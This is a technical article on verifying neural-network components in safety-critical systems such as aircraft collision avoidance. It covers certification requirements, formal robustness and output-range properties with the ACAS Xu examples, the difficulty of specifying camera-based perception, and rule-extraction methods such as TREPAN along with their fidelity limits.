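# Verifying machine learning components in safety-critical software: rule extraction, formal proof, and static and dynamic testing

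## Safety-critical software and why learned components are hard to verify

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. It helps fly aircraft, brake cars, control train signals and deliver insulin. Before it enters service, its developers must verify it, which means showing by proof, analysis, review or testing that it meets its stated requirements. The established verification methods were developed for programs that people wrote line by line.

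Developers now want to use learned components in these systems. These are parts, mostly neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Some tasks, such as spotting an obstacle on a railway line in a camera image, are very hard to program by hand. In other cases a network takes less space. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group that included Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway SNCF, gives the example of ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural-network version needs about 3 megabytes, against 2 gigabytes for the lookup tables it would replace. But ordinary verification relies on features of hand-written software that a network does not have.

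### From requirement to running code

Aviation follows an unusually strict and well-documented version of the ordinary process, which Moy and Ledinot (2013) describe in *Testing or Formal Verification*. Engineers start from the requirements for a whole system, such as a fuel system, and derive high-level requirements for its software. They then write a design, consisting of an architecture and a set of low-level requirements detailed enough to code from ("function F computes these outputs from these inputs"). A programmer writes source code to match, and a compiler turns it into the executable program. Reviewers check each product against the one it was derived from. Testers run the executable against both the high-level and low-level requirements, using inputs inside and outside the expected range.

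Trace links connect every requirement to the design and code that implement it, and every piece of code back to its requirement. According to NASA's Software Engineering Handbook, following the links in both directions exposes design elements that no code implements and code that has no parent in the design. Aviation developers have to show that no code without a parent requirement, which they call "extraneous" code, remains. Moy and Ledinot put the cost of verification at up to seven times that of all other development work.

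The amount of verification a developer must do depends on the integrity level, the grade of rigour that a standard assigns to a function according to how bad its failure would be. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes the aviation scheme. Safety engineers sort failures into five categories, from "catastrophic" (the aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing) down to "no effect", and the category determines a level from A to E. In the edition of the software standard that the paper describes, level A software had to meet 66 objectives, level B 65, level C 57 and level D 28. Other industries use different scales; the general industrial standard, for example, has four levels.

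At the top level, regulators want any single catastrophic failure condition to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Rushby derives this figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which accumulates about 10⁷ hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, for a total of 100. If none of these conditions is to be expected in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of at most about 1/(10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

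The target is a failure rate, but the objectives all concern correctness, and higher levels only add more of them. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures. Rushby's answer, built on earlier work by other researchers, is that the evidence supports a claim of possible perfection, meaning a certain probability that the software will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. More checking raises that probability. The record up to 2013 was at least consistent with this, since Moy and Ledinot reported that no deaths had been attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements since 1992. That finding does not cover faulty requirements, to which Rushby traces most software errors.

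### Proof, static testing and dynamic testing on one line of code

Three kinds of checking do most of the work, and a single line of ordinary code is enough to tell them apart:

`t = d / v;`

Here d is the distance to an obstacle in metres, v the closing speed in metres per second, and t the time to impact in seconds. The requirement is that t is between 0 and 5,000 whenever d is between 0 and 5,000 and v is between 1 and 100.

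Dynamic testing means running the line of code. A tester sets d = 1,000 and v = 50 and checks that the result is 20. A robustness test might set v = 0, outside the permitted range, to see whether the program handles it or crashes. Each run checks only one pair of values, but it tests the real program, including any effects of the compiler and processor.

Static testing means examining the line without running it. A reviewer or code-scanning tool checks whether d and v have received values before this point, whether both use metres, whether anything upstream stops v from reaching zero, and which requirement the line serves. This can reveal a missing guard against division by zero before anyone has thought of a test for it.

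Formal verification proves that the property holds for every permitted input. An engineer writes the requirement as a contract, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the output. The quotient d/v grows as d grows and shrinks as v grows, so its smallest value is 0 and its largest is 5,000/1 = 5,000. The property therefore holds for all pairs, including those no tester would try. If the engineer loosens the precondition to allow v = 0, the proof fails, and v = 0 is the counterexample. The proof also depends on its assumptions matching the real system. If the speed sensor can report zero, the program can still crash even though the proof is valid. The argument above also ignores the rounding that a real processor performs.

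Proof tools for ordinary code have been in industrial use for years. Moy and Ledinot report that Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, cite a figure of 95% for the share of such proof steps that a solver completes unaided. They also describe Astrée, a tool that checks C programs of a few million lines for run-time errors such as division by zero, with very few false alarms. Astrée works without running the code, but it counts as a formal method because it is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. A classical theorem shows that no tool can decide automatically, for every program, whether it is correct, so Astrée's designers accept that it will sometimes flag a correct program. Urban and Miné treat this practice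 as the standard for verifying learned components.

### What a trained network is

A feedforward neural network is a function built from many small identical steps. Zhang and Li (2020), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, a review of 83 papers, describe the parts. The network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers, and numbers flow in one direction from the input layer to the output layer. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the products, usually with a constant called the bias. It then passes the sum z through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

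ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative sum becomes zero. Without this step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum, and the network could represent only straight-line relationships.

A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights of a real network. In supervised learning, the usual method for this kind of application, developers collect examples of inputs paired with the right answers. The algorithm then adjusts the weights in many small steps to bring the network's answers closer to the right ones. Delseny and colleagues point out that data determine how a learned program behaves, whereas a classical program's behaviour depends on its instructions.

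A network small enough to work through by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

An alarm sounds when y is above 1. Suppose that training produced biases of zero, a weight of −1 from x2 to h2, and a weight of 1 on each of the other five connections.

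If x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3, the two sums are 1.1 and 0.5. Both are positive, so h1 = 1.1, h2 = 0.5 and y = 1.6, and the alarm sounds. If x1 = −0.4 and x2 = 0.6, the sums are 0.2 and −1.0. ReLU turns the negative sum into zero, so h1 = 0.2, h2 = 0 and y = 0.2, and the alarm stays silent.

### What is missing when a network replaces code

We cannot tell whether those two answers were right, because the definition fixes when the alarm does sound, but nothing so far fixes when it should. Real projects have a milder form of the same problem. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, observe that the intended behaviour of a learned component emerges implicitly from its training, whereas ordinary engineering would set it out in a list of "shall" statements. Delseny and colleagues call the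 missing quality specifiability, the extent to which a list of requirements can describe a system correctly and completely. Specifiability is weakest for perception, since nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Neural networks also lack a design that a reviewer can read. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (first version 2024) points out that conventional assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of the system. A patient reader can work out what a network with six weights does, but this becomes practically impossible with many thousands, even though every weight can be inspected. Some machine learning models don't have this problem. Delseny and colleagues note that a trained decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of explicit tests on the inputs, yields a full set of low-level requirements.

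Each part of a program must also be linked to a requirement. The weight −1 in the example affects the output for a large share of inputs, but it has no parent requirement. Under the tracing rule for ordinary code, neither does any other weight in a network. The FAA describes the links as broken because the designer can neither derive the weights from higher-level requirements nor show that the weights cover those requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the aviation software standard, because the training process and the weights take the place of source code and no requirements document specifies either.

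Losing the links also disables a useful check. For the most critical aviation software, tests written from the requirements must exercise the branches in the code. Rushby points out that, besides ensuring thorough testing, this forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code and exposes code that no requirement calls for. In a neural network, every neuron takes some part in every answer, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues remark, and a developer learns almost nothing from that figure.

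Part of the old process still works, because the program that multiplies, adds and applies ReLU is ordinary software that engineers can trace to the description of the network. The FAA points out that the trace stops at that description. A program can therefore reproduce every weight correctly and still compute the wrong function.

A neural network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. Zhang and Li state that such a network acts deterministically, and the example above will return 1.6 for (0.8, 0.3) every time. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also makes the common complaint that neural networks break this assumption, which is mistaken when the weights are fixed. The uncertainty is in how well behaviour learned from a sample of cases matches what the designers wanted in all the others. A European aviation report quoted in the same paper makes this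 point, stating that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." This is a serious problem for Rushby's account of why correctness evidence works, because it is hard to argue that a learned component is possibly perfect when Delseny and colleagues expect its results to be generally somewhat in error, by construction.

### Frozen networks and four ways to check them

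Everything above assumes that the weights are fixed. The FAA calls such a component "learned" AI: training ends before release, and the fixed result goes through safety assurance as part of the design. Developers may record data in service and train a better version, but each new version needs its own assurance, because a proof or test result for one set of weights does not automatically apply to another. "Learning" AI keeps changing its weights during operation, so nobody can check every version in advance, and the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. Zhang and Li also distinguish offline from online training, and mention a NASA flight control system that used both. The FAA treats learning systems as a research topic, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the American and European regulators are both starting with frozen networks only.

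Engineers have four main methods for verifying a frozen network. Rule extraction derives if-then rules or a decision tree from the trained network, and is meant to give reviewers a readable account of it, provided the rules agree with the network. Formal verification aims for the strongest result, either a proof that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a given set or a counterexample. Static testing examines the training data, code and model files for defects without running the component. Dynamic testing runs the component on chosen inputs and checks the outputs, which gives direct evidence about the real program, but only for the inputs tried. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review of certification approaches that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality.

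## Stating what a learned component must do

A proof needs a precise statement to prove, and a test needs some way of telling a right output from a wrong one. For a neural network, a property can supply both, in the same form as the contract for `t = d / v`. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define it in this way:

for all x in D_in, f(x) lies in D_out

Here f is the network, x is a list of input numbers, D_in is the set of inputs that the requirement covers, and D_out is the set of acceptable outputs. For the two-neuron network, D_in could be all pairs of numbers between −1 and 1, and D_out all numbers up to 3. The property is then "the output never exceeds 3", which is either true or false even though nobody has decided what the alarm is for.

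Verification tools take D_in and D_out as given. If an engineer chooses them badly, a tool may prove a property irrelevant to safety or report a violation in a network that behaves acceptably.

### Robustness, monotonicity and output ranges

According to Urban and Miné, most formal methods for neural networks check either that the output stays stable when the input is disturbed or that the output is not hazardous. Three networks from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace provide examples of both. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes them among the test problems for that year's contest between verification tools. The networks estimate the remaining useful life of a component, such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump, from sensor readings taken over time. Maintenance crews could use the estimate to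 decide when to replace the part, and pilots could see it in flight. Each network has 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. Collins wrote three kinds of property for them.

Local robustness means that small changes to one known input x0 do not change the answer. For a network that sorts inputs into classes:

for all x with |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε for every input i, class(x) = class(x0)

For a network that outputs a quantity, the conclusion becomes |f(x) − f(x0)| ≤ δ, where δ is the largest acceptable change. Collins picks x0 at random from its test data and lets 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%. Because the networks have at least 400 inputs, these properties do not cover a fault that disturbs many readings at once.

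The two-neuron network is simple enough to check by hand. ReLU never makes a number smaller, so y is at least (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, and the alarm sounds whenever x1 is above 0.5. It therefore sounds at (0.8, 0.3), and still sounds if each input changes by less than 0.3. If x1 falls by exactly 0.3, the input becomes (0.5, 0.3), where y = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and the alarm stays silent. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different answer, here 0.3, the maximal safe radius.

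Monotonicity means that raising an input never lowers the output (or never raises it, if the two should move in opposite directions):

for all x and x′ that differ only in input i, if x′_i ≥ x_i then f(x′) ≥ f(x)

For instance, an estimate of remaining life should not go up when a reading that indicates wear gets worse. Collins also checks this monotonicity property locally, with shifts of 5% to 20% from a known point. The two-neuron network is monotonic in x1 because both weights on x1 are positive. It is not monotonic in x2. With x1 = 0, the output falls from 0.5 to 0 as x2 goes from −0.5 to 0, then rises back to 0.5.

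An output-range property, which Collins calls an "if-then" property, ties a box of inputs to an interval of outputs:

if a_i ≤ x_i ≤ b_i for every input i, then c ≤ f(x) ≤ d

Collins supplies several such properties, with input ranges of different widths. Writing them takes more engineering knowledge than writing robustness properties, because someone has to know how much life a pump with given readings should have left. A script can generate robustness properties from test data.

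Writing such a formula in a tool's input format can introduce errors. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, show a robustness property for an image network that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard file format. Engineers also have to write the property in negated form, because the tools search for counterexamples. The format had no formally defined syntax and could not express properties that compare two runs of the same network, such as general monotonicity. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, adds a formal grammar and allows several networks in one property.

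### ACAS Xu and its ten properties

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft, the "ownship", how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the "intruder". Precomputed lookup tables give every possible advisory a score in each encounter state, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each of the five tables corresponds to one possible previous advisory and covers nearly 90 million states. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) proposes replacing the tables with much smaller neural networks that approximate the scores.

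Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe the version that became the standard test case. Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

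Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and right turns (3 degrees per second). The previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of 45 networks runs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 1 is an output range. If the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay at or below 1,500:

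if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then score(clear of conflict) ≤ 1,500

Property 3 concerns the choice of advisory. If the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network must not advise "clear of conflict":

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then score(clear of conflict) is not the lowest of the five

It applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three handle encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last at least another minute.

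The numbers in property 3 make it much narrower than its description in words. At those speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from passing. The property also rules out only one advisory and does not require the network to choose a turn that avoids a collision. Katz and colleagues left to future work the question of whether following the advisories keeps the aircraft apart.

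A counterexample can mean that the network is wrong or that the property is. Property 2 says that "clear of conflict" must never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples on 35 of the 36 networks they checked, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the property had not allowed for this. With property 8, the error appears to be in the network. This property says that after a "weak left" advisory, with a large vertical separation, the network may only repeat "weak left" or switch to "clear of conflict". The researchers found an input that violated the property and where the network's output contradicted the lookup table, and they planned to retrain the network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision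 Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) later checked property 8 on an exact compressed copy of the tables and found that it holds there, which supports the conclusion that the network was wrong.

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the tables state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where the correct output is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it is a turn. Networks can evidently satisfy most of the ten properties and still differ from the tables in a large share of the states that require a turn. Many of these differences may be harmless, since *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that the compressed versions did as well as the original table in simulated encounters. But the ten properties are too few and too narrow to distinguish the harmless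 differences from the others.

### Properties over a whole state space

One remedy is to make the table itself the requirement. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes earlier work that divided the ACAS Xu state space into boxes along the grid lines of the table. For each box, a verification tool checks that every advisory the network can give is consistent with the table's:

for every box B and all x in B, advisory(x) is among the table's advisories for B

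Where the check fails, the aircraft can carry the corresponding part of the table and use it instead of the network. The result covers every state, unlike a list of hand-picked situations. But it depends on having a trusted table, and most learned components don't replace one.

Global properties are also possible without a table. Ladner and colleagues include a set of control problems, with two to six state variables each, in which a network marks out a set S of states as safe. Two conditions must hold throughout a bounded state space X:

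for all x in X, if x is in S, then x obeys the safety limits and next(x) is also in S

where next(x) is the state one step later, with the controller acting. If both conditions hold, a system that starts in S stays within its safety limits indefinitely, provided that the model used to compute next(x) is accurate.

Robustness can also be global, meaning that any two inputs within δ of each other must give outputs within ε of each other. Katz and colleagues checked this property by placing two copies of a network side by side, but could prove it only for small networks.

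### Why camera images resist specification

A box in the five ACAS Xu inputs describes a situation that a pilot would recognise. A camera-based component instead receives pixel values, 150,528 of them for one of the competition's image networks. A pedestrian detector should report a pedestrian for every image that contains one, so D_in is the set of all such images. Nobody can write that set down. A formula that identified those images from their pixel values would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so there would be no need to train a network.

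Taking D_in to be all possible images doesn't help, because most combinations of pixel values look like noise. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network receives in operation are usually a small part of the possible ones, and that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour outside that part. In most cases that part has no precise mathematical definition, so developers use substitutes.

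The most common one is a collection of small regions around known images. A traffic-sign benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe uses three test images for each of three networks and lets every pixel vary by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units. These regions don't include the same sign seen from another angle or half covered in snow. Regions based on physical changes can be just as small. Another benchmark covers the range of values that each pixel takes as an indoor camera moves, but the movements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

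A generative model, a network that turns a few numbers into an image, allows larger changes. In one benchmark, the generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. One input sets the distance to that vehicle and four more control the surroundings, so D_in is again a box, here with five dimensions. The property is that a second network, given the generated image, estimates a distance close to the one set in the input. Researchers have used the same method in proofs about steering. Such a proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so it does not cover a motorcycle at night if no input produces one.

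Developers can also treat the training data as an implicit requirement that the network handle these examples, and similar ones, as the labels indicate. Urban and Miné object that guarantees tied to the data cannot ensure an acceptable failure rate in all circumstances. The data also leave unclear which inputs count as similar. German images alone, for example, do not establish whether a network was supposed to work in Belgium. One of the traffic-sign networks, trained on German signs, classified 96% of German test images correctly, but 88% of Belgian ones and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the testers had kept only sign types that the countries share.

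An operational design domain can define which inputs a learned component must handle. It states the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as the country, road type, weather, light and speed range. Engineers can write it, regulators can review it, and developers can check whether their data cover it. But its terms are ordinary words, and no formula converts "light rain at dusk" into a set of pixel values. It also doesn't specify the correct answer for any given image within the domain.

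### Local robustness as a stand-in for safety

Most of the competition's image problems are about local robustness, largely because people can write down a region around a known image. Local robustness is a weak substitute for the requirement we wanted. Katz and colleagues define it as giving the same answer throughout the region, whether or not that answer is right, so a detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition avoids this by requiring the true label throughout, but that requirement can be applied only to labelled images, and the component will see unlabelled ones in service.

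Requiring a network to withstand larger changes to its input can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues tested networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, trained to withstand changes of a given size in every pixel. One network, trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, classified 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly, and a verifier proved the correct answer robust to such changes for 66.0%. For the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

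Local robustness is still worth checking because a correct network must have it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera image in which turning one pixel green changes a network's output from a red traffic light to a green one. Both versions of the image show the same red light, so one output must be wrong. We can conclude this without defining a traffic light in terms of pixels.

This argument holds only if the true answer is the same throughout the region, and sometimes it should change. The alarm in the two-neuron network sounds at (0.51, 0), where y = 1.02, and is silent at (0.49, 0), where y = 0.98. Any alarm that is sometimes on and sometimes off has to switch somewhere, and a robustness property whose region includes the switching point would wrongly forbid the switch. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network. At three of them, the network's answer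 stayed the same under changes of up to 0.1 in every input, while at the other two the limit was between 0.025 and 0.05. They expect that engineers will have to set the acceptable amount of change separately for different inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a variant that allows the answer to change, but only close to the boundary between classes.

A wrong answer does not always lead to an accident. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the traffic-light error potentially unsafe "if there is no fallback safety measure". So local robustness over a well-chosen region is necessary for the network to be correct there, but not always for the vehicle to be safe. For a camera-based component, a counterexample to local robustness is often more informative than a proof, because it shows a definite error, while a proof covers only images very close to one image.

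## Extracting rules from a trained network

The first method for extracting readable rules from a trained network dates from 1988. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) counts 81 distinct methods in 89 papers and finds that most of the methods suit only shallow networks.

Rule extraction is attractive for safety-critical software because the extracted rules might serve as the missing low-level requirements. A reviewer can compare a rule with what the component is supposed to do, but this checks the network only to the extent that the rules match its behavior.

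### Reading the weights or querying the network

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, sorted the methods into three classes by how much they use the network's internal structure, and most later surveys have kept these classes. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to the outputs it produces for a set of inputs. Decompositional methods use the weights to derive rules for each neuron, then combine them into rules that lead from the network's inputs to its output. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches by examining the neurons but deriving rules that link inputs and outputs directly.

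Many decompositional methods follow a procedure called Subset, which works on neurons that are either on (1) or off (0). For example, a neuron might have three such inputs, a, b and c, with weights 3, 2 and 2, and switch on when the weighted sum exceeds 4. Subset first tests each input alone, but the largest sum is 3, so none is enough. It then tests pairs. The sum is 5 for a with either b or c, but only 4 for b and c. This gives two rules, "if a and b, then on" and "if a and c, then on". A rule requiring all three inputs would be redundant. After extracting rules for every neuron, Subset substitutes the rules for the hidden neurons into those for the output until only the network's inputs are left.

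The search grows quickly because a neuron with n inputs has up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs. To limit the search, researchers have capped the number of conditions in a rule or trained networks with few connections. Treating a neuron as either on or off also distorts its behaviour, because a ReLU neuron can output any number from zero upwards. Newer methods such as DeepRED fit a decision tree to each neuron's behaviour and merge the trees. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, DeepRED's running time can grow exponentially with the depth of the network and the amount of training data. A later method, ECLAIRE, was designed to remove this problem.

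### TREPAN, a method that only queries

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1996) introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, never looks at the weights. It builds a decision tree from the network's answers, as follows:

1. The network labels all the training examples, and the tree starts as a single leaf containing them.
2. TREPAN chooses which leaf to expand by computing reach × (1 − fidelity) for each one. Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree.
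3. It collects at least 1,000 cases for the chosen leaf. If too few training examples arrive there, it makes up new ones. It draws each input at random, following the spread of that input's values in the training data and respecting the tests higher up the tree. The network labels these cases too.
4. It finds the single test that best separates the classes, and tries to improve it by turning it into an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".
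5. For each new branch, it queries the network further to find out whether nearly all cases there belong to one class. If it is 95% confident that at least 95% do, the branch ends. Otherwise the branch joins the queue for expansion.
6. It stops when the queue is empty or the tree has 15 tests.

Being able to make up cases is the main advantage over ordinary tree learning. Ordinary algorithms have to choose the lowest tests in a tree from the handful of training examples that get that far. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with one such algorithm, C4.5, on four tasks:

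| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were also small, averaging 10 tests on the protein-coding task against 155 for C4.5. But on the promoter task, the tree and the network gave different answers for one case in seven. TREPAN also draws the value of each input separately, so its made-up cases can combine values that never occur together in reality, and the tree may use tests to reproduce the network's behaviour on those cases.

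### What a fidelity of 93.75% can hide

The two-neuron network shows how to read such figures. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, TREPAN would first test whether x1 is above 0.5, because no other threshold on a single input separates alarm from no alarm as well. If we stop there, the extracted rule is "alarm if x1 is above 0.5, otherwise no alarm".

The rule never gives a false alarm, since y is at least 2·x1. But the network also sounds the alarm in two corners of the square where the rule does not. When x2 is larger than x1, the second neuron is off and y = x1 + x2, which can exceed 1 even if x1 is small. At (0.4, 0.9), for instance, h1 = 1.3, h2 = 0 and y = 1.3. Similarly, when x2 is less than −x1, the first neuron is off and y = x1 − x2. Each corner is a triangle with two sides of length 0.5 and an area of 0.125, so together they make up 0.25/4 = 6.25% of the square. The region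 where x1 is above 0.5 makes up another 25%.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree:

fidelity = 1 − Prob(rules(x) ≠ network(x))

Fidelity here is 93.75%, but the rule misses a fifth of the network's alarms, because the network raises an alarm on 31.25% of the square and the rule on only 25%. The fidelity figure doesn't show this because it averages over all inputs and gives a missed alarm the same weight as any other disagreement.

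Measured fidelity also depends on the test inputs. If x2 stays between −0.5 and 0.5 in the test data, no input falls in the two corners and the measured fidelity is 100%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations to copy or probe a model, points out that fidelity can be high on ordinary test data even when entire branches of a tree are missed, and favors also measuring it on inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space.

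Coverage, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues call completeness, is the share of inputs to which some rule applies. The rule "alarm if x1 is above 0.5" covers a quarter of the square and agrees with the network everywhere in it. Adding "otherwise none" raises coverage to 100%, but the added rule disagrees with the network on one in twelve of the inputs it covers. A reviewer may find a partial set of reliable rules more useful than a complete set with unknown errors.

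Correctness is how well the rules match the true answers, rather than the network's. We have no true answers for the example, so we will assume that the alarm was meant to sound exactly when x1 is above 0.5. The extracted rule is then 100% correct, but the network gives false alarms in both corners. A reviewer who compared the rule with the requirement would find a perfect match and approve a faulty network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, shows that this conflict is unavoidable, because wherever the network is wrong, the rules either reproduce the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Verification requires rules that reproduce the network's errors.

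Adding rules reduces the missed alarms slowly, because the boundaries of the two corners are diagonal and rules that test one input at a time can only approximate a diagonal with steps. Adding "alarm if x1 is above 0.25 and x2 is above 0.75", and its mirror image for negative x2, reduces the missed alarms from 20% to 10%. Reducing them to 1% takes 38 extra rules, and no finite number of steps removes them all. A single oblique rule, which tests a weighted sum of inputs, can cover a whole corner, such as "alarm if x1 + x2 is above 1". Oblique rules are harder to read when the sum has dozens of terms.

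### An adaptive network in an F-15

Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004), in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, tried rule extraction on a network that had been used in flight. NASA, Boeing and two partners in West Virginia had built an experimental flight controller for a modified F-15 fighter that could simulate actuator failures in flight. A frozen network supplied baseline estimates of the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which describe how the aircraft responds to changes in its motion and to its controls. Other networks kept learning in flight so that the controller could adapt if a failure changed the aerodynamics. These adaptive networks were the hardest to verify because they could add neurons as they learned and might settle on a poor or wrong solution.

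Unlike in the ReLU networks described so far, each neuron in these networks stores a point in the input space. An input belongs to the neuron whose point is nearest, so the neurons divide the space into cells. Training moves the points and adds new ones.

The extraction algorithm turns each cell into one rule. It collects the training inputs that fall into the cell, finds the smallest and largest value of each variable, and joins the resulting intervals with "and". The rule's conclusion is the cell's class or, if the outputs are numbers, an interval for each output.

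Darrah and colleagues first tested this on the Iris data, which contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. One rule classified a flower as Virginica if its sepal length was between 5.6 and 7.9, its sepal width between 2.2 and 3.8, its petal length between 4.8 and 6.9 and its petal width between 1.4 and 2.5. They trained on four fifths of the flowers, compared the rules with the network on the rest, and repeated this until every flower had been in a test set. The rules and the network agreed on 82% of the flowers.

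The shape of the cells probably explains much of the disagreement. A cell can have slanted sides, whereas a rule describes a box around the training points in that cell. Boxes can overlap or leave gaps, but the network assigns every input to exactly one cell. Darrah and colleagues call their algorithm "simplistic" and hoped to follow the true boundaries more closely, but they saw that an exact description might be no easier to understand than the weights.

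They then trained five networks, one for each aerodynamic coefficient, on data from an F-15 simulator. The rules now had intervals on both sides. In one of them, a Mach number between 0.739 and 0.774, an altitude between 20,271 and 21,234, and narrow ranges for two flow angles implied that a certain derivative lay between 0.346 and 0.409. The researchers compared the rules with the project's requirements specification and interface document, and describe several uses for the comparison:

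- A reviewer can check the intervals in the conditions against the permitted input ranges. Mach number and altitude are never zero within their permitted ranges, so a rule whose interval includes zero deserves a closer look.
- Some requirements are too vague to check against weights, such as a smooth change of the derivatives from one flight region to the next. A reviewer can compare the conclusions of neighbouring rules instead.
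- After a simulated failure, the network may learn from inputs beyond the expected ranges, and the rules show where this has happened.

These checks are sensible, but the paper reports no defects found by using them. Darrah and colleagues also propose a doubtful example, in which the rules would expose a badly initialised network whose first neurons start at zero and distort the cells. The algorithm takes its intervals from the training inputs, so a rule cannot extend beyond the data however badly the neurons are placed.

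The researchers had not yet found a way to measure the accuracy of the flight rules, which were the ones that mattered for safety. For flowers, they could count how often two class labels matched. They had no equivalent measure for continuous outputs, and planned to look at how much of the input space the rules covered and how far the boxes departed from the cells. Because the networks continued to learn, each set of rules also described them at only one moment.

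### Recent measurements

Results from 2026 are better than 82%, though still far from what a safety argument needs. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) presents a method that writes the rules as a logic program, and tests it on five networks with 32 to 128 hidden nodes. The networks were right in 95.1% to 96.3% of cases, the rules in 92.6% to 94%, and an ordinary decision tree in 84.4%. The paper cites these figures as evidence of high fidelity, but they only limit the range of possible agreement between the rules and the network. If a network is right 96.3% of the time and its rules are right 94% of the time, they disagree on between 2.3% and 9.7% of cases.

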